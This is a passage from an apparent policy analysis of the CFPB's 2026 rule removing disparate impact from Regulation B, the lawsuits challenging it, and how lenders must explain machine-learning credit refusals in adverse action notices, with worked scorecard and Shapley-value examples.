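On 22 April 2026, the CFPB published its rule removing the effects test from Regulation B, effective 21 July. It adopted the rule as proposed after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of which opposed it.

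The CFPB relied mainly on *Inclusive Communities*, the 2015 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The Court said that an anti-discrimination law covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of actions and not just to the actor's state of mind, and if that reading fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and employment law covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker. ECOA bans discrimination against an applicant "on the basis of" race, and the CFPB concluded that this wording does not refer to consequences.

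Consumer advocates disagree. The National Association of Consumer Advocates argues in its *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025) that "on the basis of" itself refers to effects. The Supreme Court used the phrase in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the employment case that established disparate impact, and Congress wrote ECOA three years later. The CFPB replied that the Court had used "on the basis of" and "because of" interchangeably in *Griggs*. The CFPB's argument is stronger, because if such a common phrase were enough, almost every anti-discrimination law would cover disparate impact.

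The CFPB has more difficulty distinguishing ECOA from section 805 of the Fair Housing Act, which covers home lending. Like ECOA, section 805 simply bans discrimination, yet in *Inclusive Communities* the Court held that it covers disparate impact too. The CFPB answers that section 805 also contains an exemption for appraisers who consider factors other than race. That exemption would be pointless if the section covered only intentional discrimination, whereas ECOA's exemptions protect conduct that would otherwise be disparate treatment, such as scoring an applicant's age. But the CFPB concedes in a footnote that Congress added the appraiser exemption long after it wrote section 805, which makes the exemption weak evidence of what the original words meant.

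The two sides also read ECOA's punitive damages provision differently. It requires courts to consider how far a lender's violation was intentional, and advocates infer from this that some violations can be unintentional. The CFPB says the provision may only distinguish degrees of intent, from recklessness to malice.

ECOA's history supports the challengers. When Congress extended the act to race in 1976, a Senate report said that courts and agencies were free to consider the effects of a lender's practices, and cited *Griggs* as a guide. The Federal Reserve, which was then responsible for Regulation B, added the effects test to it the next year. The Justice Department, the Treasury and other agencies endorsed disparate impact under ECOA in a joint statement in 1994. Bills to limit the act to intentional discrimination failed in 1995 and 1997.

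The CFPB answers that none of this can override the text. Some of its supporters add that the Senate report came two years after Congress wrote the key wording in 1974, but this objection is weak because Congress re-enacted the whole statute in 1976. The CFPB has a stronger argument about the courts. In 2015 the Supreme Court could cite nine appeals courts that had accepted disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act. The CFPB counts two that accepted it under ECOA, both with little analysis, and two that assumed it applied without deciding. One of the two decisions accepting it was later vacated on other grounds.

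### The lawsuits

The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued the CFPB in Washington on 27 May 2026. One of the three, Rise Economy, is a Californian non-profit with more than 300 members, including community lenders and housing counsellors. The other two are BLDS, which sells statistical analysis for fair lending compliance, and SolasAI, which sells software that detects and reduces bias in credit models.

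BLDS and SolasAI say they have already lost work because of the rule. Their commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about the plaintiffs' claims about how useful disparate impact testing is, but it doesn't affect what ECOA means. It may also help them in court, where an organisation must show that the rule directly interfered with its core business activities, which plaintiffs often fail to do (Mayer Brown, 2026). A company can usually prove lost customers more easily than a charity can prove harm to its mission.

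The plaintiffs also object to how the CFPB made the rule. They say it allowed only 32 days for comments, including Thanksgiving, and that Russell Vought, the acting director, had no lawful authority to issue it. Consumer Finance Monitor doubts the claim about Vought. It adds that a victory on procedure would send the rule back to the CFPB without settling whether ECOA covers disparate impact. If the courts reach that question, it expects the trial and appeals courts to side with the plaintiffs and the Supreme Court to be much less receptive.

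The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule applies while the case continues. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the plaintiffs' motion for summary judgment was due on 29 September and the CFPB's response and cross-motion on 10 November. The last brief is due on 12 January 2027, and a ruling before then is unlikely.

On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit, in federal court in Massachusetts. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that NCLC, the consumer group that has criticised the rule, is one of the organisations representing them.

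Even if the plaintiffs win and the effects test is restored, the OCC could still choose not to examine for disparate impact. It stopped those examinations under the executive order while the test was still in force. Lenders would also face little liability for what they did while the CFPB rule was in effect, because ECOA protects a lender that relied in good faith on an official CFPB rule, even if a court later strikes it down.

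### The lenders' case

Lenders objected to disparate impact under ECOA long before 2025. The American Financial Services Association, which represents consumer lenders, argued in a letter to the CFPB that the doctrine had no legal basis under the act, but stressed that it supported the ban on discriminatory treatment (AFSA 2018).

In letters on the 2025 proposal, as summarised by the CFPB, industry groups said that lenders already have every incentive to lend to creditworthy people and to drop policies that hinder such lending. They also complained of inconsistent enforcement, and credit unions described shifting examination findings. Another industry group said the CFPB had used disparate impact to press independent mortgage lenders to open branches and lend more to particular groups, which ECOA does not require.

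The complaint about inconsistency is convincing. A bank could not know in advance whether a ratio of 0.78 would cause trouble, or how much accuracy it had to give up to improve the ratio. But regulators could have dealt with this by publishing a threshold and a tolerance for lost accuracy. The argument from incentives is less persuasive for machine learning. If models A and B are about equally profitable, the bank has little financial reason to look for model B.

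Industry groups took different positions. The Innovation Council, whose members include Upstart, Block and Chime, defended disparate impact as a "pro-innovation framework for preventing discrimination", according to the National Fair Housing Alliance. The Consumer Bankers Association and the US Chamber of Commerce worried that the CFPB might treat a lender's voluntary efforts to narrow gaps between groups as disparate treatment.

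Several lenders therefore asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' race and studying the effects of their policies. The CFPB declined, saying that the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it had no authority over other laws. This leaves mortgage lenders without that confirmation, although they may still need such an analysis to defend themselves under the Fair Housing Act.

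### The liability that remains

Borrowers can still bring disparate impact claims over mortgages, home equity loans and home improvement loans under the Fair Housing Act. The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate impact regulation, but NCLC argues that the claims would survive because they rest on the statute and the 2015 Supreme Court decision.

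For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, a borrower who relies on ECOA must now persuade a court to reject the CFPB's reading. Federal agencies are unlikely to bring such cases. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces ECOA against many non-bank lenders, has also ended disparate impact enforcement.

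State law is the main alternative. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong credit discrimination laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a credit decision with a disparate impact may be illegal there. But in Executive Order 14281, the president also told the Attorney General to examine whether federal law overrides state disparate impact rules.

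LexBlog's *CFPB finalizes Regulation B Subpart A rule largely as proposed* (2026) predicts that lenders will do less disparate impact testing under ECOA and more work on disparate treatment and proxies. It expects them to keep testing for disparate impact where the Fair Housing Act or state law requires it. A large card issuer with customers in every state may find it simpler to keep testing one national model than to stop.

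States have limited means of investigating national banks. New York's attorney general asked several national banks for lending data to see whether they had broken the state's fair lending law. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that a state may sue a national bank to enforce such a law but may not inspect the bank or issue its own subpoenas, because federal law reserves that kind of supervision largely to the OCC. A state therefore needs grounds for a lawsuit before it can see the bank's model. It can start from public data for mortgages, but no comparable source exists for credit cards.

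Massachusetts did not face this restriction in its case against Earnest, a student lender that is not a national bank. On 10 July 2025, four days before the OCC issued Bulletin 2025-16, the state's attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest. The state alleged that Earnest's underwriting model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that Earnest had not adequately tested its models for such effects. The settlement requires Earnest to test its models for fair lending problems, maintain written controls over them and report to the attorney general. To get the same records from a national bank, Massachusetts would have had to sue and seek them through the court.

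## Telling applicants why a model refused them credit

ECOA and section 1002.9 of Regulation B require lenders to explain a refusal in an adverse action notice, so an applicant can learn something about a bank's model without suing. According to FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), the notices are meant to discourage discrimination, help people find errors in their records and show them how to improve their chances next time.

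### Who gets a notice

A lender takes adverse action when it refuses credit in the amount or on the terms requested, closes an account or worsens its terms, or turns down a request for a higher limit. The CFPB's July 2026 examination procedures, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026), list the current deadlines. A lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant. If someone asks for $10,000 and the lender offers $5,000, it has 90 days from making that offer to send a notice, but doesn't have to send one if the applicant takes the smaller loan.

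A lender's notice to a consumer must be in writing and name the federal agency that enforces ECOA for that lender. The lender can include its reasons or tell the applicant how to request them within 60 days. It must answer a request within 30 days. Businesses with revenue of up to $1 million have similar rights, though the lender may tell them the decision orally. A larger business gets written reasons only if it asks for them in writing.

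The duty to notify applicants of the reasons they were refused credit comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), so the OCC checks these notices only at the smaller banks it supervises. The CFPB checks them at the larger ones, presumably including notices of mortgage refusals.

The CFPB's 2026 rule did not change these duties. The July procedures list three changes: the rule removed the effects test, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and set new limits on special-purpose credit programmes, which lenders design for particular groups of borrowers.

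### What counts as a specific reason

The lender must give the "principal" reasons for its decision. Saying that the applicant fell short of the bank's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. Under the official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, for example, the notice must include it, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

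The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help.

When a model and a loan officer both assess an application, the bank must give reasons from the stage the applicant failed. If the applicant passes the model and the officer then refuses the loan, the bank must give the officer's reasons. If the score falls in a grey band between passing and failing and the officer refuses the loan after further review, the bank must give reasons from both stages.

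The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender that relied even partly on a credit report to tell the applicant so. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. These factors explain the credit score and may have little to do with the refusal. For example, a bank's model might combine a credit score with bank account data and refuse someone mainly because of irregular deposits. The key factors might be a short credit history and high card balances, so they would not tell the applicant about the deposits. Under the commentary, disclosing the key factors therefore does not satisfy ECOA's requirement to give reasons for the refusal.

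When a lender refuses credit because of alternative data, such as a rental history, the applicant's rights depend on how the lender obtained the data, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). If the data came in a consumer report, the lender must identify the source so that the applicant can dispute mistakes. If the applicant supplied the data, the lender doesn't have to identify the source, but ECOA still requires it to give specific reasons for the refusal.

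### Choosing reasons from a scorecard

On a scorecard, most refused applicants lose points on several factors, and the bank has to decide which were the principal ones. The commentary describes two methods. The bank can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. The bank then gives the factors with the largest shortfalls as its reasons.

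Suppose a scorecard has three factors and the bank gives two reasons for refusing credit. Card utilisation is the share of a credit limit that the customer is using.

| | Card utilisation | Account age | Cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| Average at or just above the pass mark | 45 | 30 | 30 |
| Shortfall | **25** | **15** | 10 |
| Average for all applicants | 30 | 35 | 35 |
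| Shortfall | 10 | **20** | **15** |

For the same applicant and scorecard, the first method produces card utilisation and account age as the reasons for refusal, while the second produces account age and cash flow.

Some lenders use a third method, according to FinRegLab, and cite the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the maximum points. They don't have to recalculate anything when the pass mark changes. If the maximums here were 60, 40 and 50, the shortfalls would be 40, 25 and 30, and the reasons would be card utilisation and cash flow. The three methods would then give three different pairs of reasons. The commentary allows other methods if their results are "substantially similar" to those of either approved method, but this is a loose standard because the two approved methods can give different reasons.

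The first method is probably the most useful to applicants who want to reapply, because it compares them with people who only just qualified.

### Dividing up a machine-learning score

A machine-learning model has no table of points, so the bank needs another way to work out how much each input contributed. Many lenders use Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. The software begins with the average prediction for a comparison group. It then switches the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time and records how much the prediction moves at each step. Because the order of the switches can matter, it averages over all possible orders:

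Shapley value of an input = average over all orders of (prediction after switching the input − prediction just before)

The values for all the inputs add up to the difference between the prediction for the applicant and the group's average. Twenty inputs can be ordered in more than two quintillion ways, so the software uses shortcuts or estimates.

Suppose a model with two inputs estimates the chance of default as follows:

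| | Regular deposits | Irregular deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Older account | 4% | 7% |
| New account | 6% | 16% |

The applicant has a new account and irregular deposits, while everyone in the comparison group has an older account and regular deposits. The software divides the 12-percentage-point increase, from 4% to 16%, between these two differences. If it switches the account first, the account adds 2 points and the deposits add 10. If it switches the deposits first, they add 3 points and the account adds 9. The averages are 5.5 points for the account and 6.5 for the deposits, so the notice lists irregular deposits first.

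Neither number shows how much the estimate would fall if only one problem were fixed. It would fall by 10 points with regular deposits, or by 9 with an older account. Most of the risk comes from having both problems at once, and the Shapley method splits that part evenly between the two inputs. A notice listing them separately would be accurate, but it wouldn't show the applicant that fixing either one would remove most of the extra risk.

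The comparison group can change the order of the reasons. Suppose the bank compares the same applicant with all applicants, half of whom have irregular deposits and a fifth of whom have new accounts, and the two traits are unrelated. The new account now contributes 5.8 points and the irregular deposits 3.6, because irregular deposits are more common in this group. FinRegLab reports that much of the standard software draws its comparison group at random from the data used to develop the model. Many lenders use approved applicants instead, because the notice has to explain a refusal, but some use all applicants.

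Correlated inputs can also make a notice repetitive or keep an important cause off it. In an example from FinRegLab, four measures of late card payments have Shapley values of 0.2, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15, and four other inputs have 0.1 each. If the bank lists the top four inputs, the applicant reads about late payments four times. The list is much more useful if the bank adds related inputs together, which gives late payments 0.7, high card utilisation 0.2, and unsecured balances and a recent bankruptcy 0.1 each. Without grouping, ten cash-flow inputs with values of 0.05 each would all be left off the notice if four unrelated inputs had 0.1 each, even though the cash-flow inputs add up to 0.5.

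Grouping inputs under too broad a heading can hide what the model used. Under FinRegLab's framework, correlation alone is not enough reason to combine inputs. Banks also have to word reasons carefully, because models often treat both very low and very high use of credit as risky, and "credit usage too high" would be false for some applicants. A bank can leave out the direction, as the commentary allows, but then the applicant doesn't know whether to use more credit or less.

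### Testing the explanations

Some early users of machine learning built a second, simpler model to imitate their underwriting model and took the reasons they gave applicants from the simpler one. FinRegLab says lenders should not use this method for notices, because it can't accurately measure what mattered in the underwriting model.

FinRegLab and economists at Stanford tested explanation tools by changing the inputs each tool had identified as important and measuring how far and in which direction the applicant's score moved. Many tools built on SHAP, a popular software library for estimating Shapley values, performed well. Others did not reliably identify the inputs that mattered for individual applicants. Even good tools' answers varied somewhat with the sample and settings.

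A bank can run a similar check on its own notices. It replaces all the inputs behind one reason for a refusal with those of a randomly chosen strong applicant, then scores the altered application. In FinRegLab's illustration, an applicant with late card payments is given the payment record of someone with none. The predicted risk falls, the late-payment reason drops from 0.7 to zero, and card utilisation becomes the top reason at 0.23.

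The reason's disappearance is weak evidence, because an input usually contributes little once it matches the tool's comparison group. How far the risk falls is more informative. FinRegLab also suggests making the same replacement for reasons left off the notice. If replacing one of those lowers the risk more than replacing the listed reasons does, the bank has probably given the applicant the wrong reasons. The check isn't conclusive, since related inputs that weren't replaced can still carry some of the same information.

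### The CFPB's two circulars

In July 2020 the CFPB was relaxed about artificial intelligence, writing in a blog post that its rules had "built-in flexibility" (Reg Report's *CFPB ponders fit between AI and adverse action notices under ECOA* (2020)). It was stricter in Circular 2022-03, issued on 26 May 2022, where it told lenders not to use a complex algorithm if doing so left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons (ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022)).

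Circular 2023-03 followed in September 2023 and dealt with the sample reasons in Regulation B, which some lenders used as a checklist. The CFPB said a lender could not choose the closest sample reason if it was not the real one. The lender also had to be specific about factors that might surprise the applicant, such as data from outside the application or credit file (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023)).

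The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it said it would issue guidance only where necessary and where it reduced the burden of compliance, and that it was cutting back enforcement. It raised no specific objection to either circular and said the withdrawals were not necessarily final.

The withdrawal changed the law very little. The commentary still requires lenders to give their actual reasons, even if those reasons seem strange, and Regulation B contains no exception for models that are hard to explain. Under the July 2026 procedures, examiners still review a sample of loan files and check whether the reasons are specific. But the withdrawal removed a plain statement that a model's complexity doesn't excuse lenders from this requirement, and it came as the CFPB was promising less enforcement.

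The CFPB may have restated the point since. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that a Circular 2026-03 of 5 May 2026 requires lenders to give specific, accurate reasons even when they use "uninterpretable" models. That description closely matches Circular 2022-03, so it may be a mistaken reference to the older document.

The penalties may not worry a large bank much. ECOA caps punitive damages at $10,000 in an individual case and, in a class action, at $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. A lender can also escape liability for an inadvertent error in a notice if it corrects the error promptly. The exception covers clerical and electronic mistakes, so a bank that deliberately chose an unreliable explanation tool would probably not qualify.

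### Stricter enforcement or flexible methods

In a submission to Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee in August, Better Markets (2026) called for an enforceable minimum standard for explanations. Before using a model, a bank would have to show that the model can give specific, accurate and individual reasons. Lenders could not cite complexity as a defence, and would have to tell people when AI played a material part in a decision and how to contest an error. Better Markets says CFPB examiners had already found banks that could not explain some of their models' refusals as the law requires.

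Barring banks from using a model's complexity as an excuse for not explaining a refusal would mostly restate existing law. Requiring them to prove before launch that a model's refusals can be explained would be a bigger change, because examiners now usually discover bad explanations after applicants have received them. But the right software can produce a list of reasons for almost any model's decisions, and it is hard to know whether the list is accurate. Better Markets proposes no measure of accuracy, so a bank could meet the standard with a plausible but wrong list.

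FinRegLab wrote its framework after discussions with large banks in a working group convened under an OCC programme, but notes that the framework does not necessarily represent the OCC's views. Some lenders want the CFPB to lengthen its short, vague, decades-old list of sample reasons. Others prefer flexibility because lenders use different models and data. They fear standard wording would discourage lenders from using new data sources that could help more people get loans.

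The lenders are right that no single tool suits every model. The Shapley software that works well for decision trees isn't the usual choice for neural networks. A longer list of sample reasons would help smaller banks, but it could also encourage the habit that Circular 2023-03 was meant to stop. Requiring banks to test the reasons they give, while letting them choose the tool, would meet most of the objections on both sides. The OCC acknowledged in its November 2026 framework that opaque systems make outcomes harder to explain, and it could ask for such tests at the banks where it enforces ECOA.

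### What a truthful reason can reveal

An accurate notice can expose a simple proxy. Massachusetts alleged that Earnest's model used the average default rate at an applicant's college. If an input like that is a principal reason for a refusal, the lender has to disclose it, and the applicant or an examiner can ask which groups it puts at a disadvantage. PYMNTS reports that the Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can also serve as proxies. A notice could reveal their use too.

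A proxy spread across many inputs is much harder to see, because each input may contribute too little to be listed in the notice. Grouping the inputs won't help if the bank splits them among a dozen unrelated headings.

Notices are also useful in an ordinary file comparison, because they record the bank's explanation before an examiner asks for one. The bank must keep records of consumer applications for 25 months.

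Applicants can't learn from even an accurate notice how a model treats different groups. In the earlier example of two loan models, model A refused 580 of 1,000 Black applicants and 400 of 1,000 white applicants. The bank could truthfully give all 980 the same reason, such as a short account history. They couldn't tell from the notices that the refusal rates differed, or that the bank had another model with a smaller gap.

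The bank could find out more by sorting the reasons by applicants' estimated race. FinRegLab reports that some lenders already track how often each reason occurs, to detect changes in the model or in who is applying. If a short account history explained half the refusals of Black applicants and a fifth of those of white applicants, the bank would know where to start looking for a less discriminatory alternative. But this would be disparate-impact analysis, which OCC examiners no longer ask to see.
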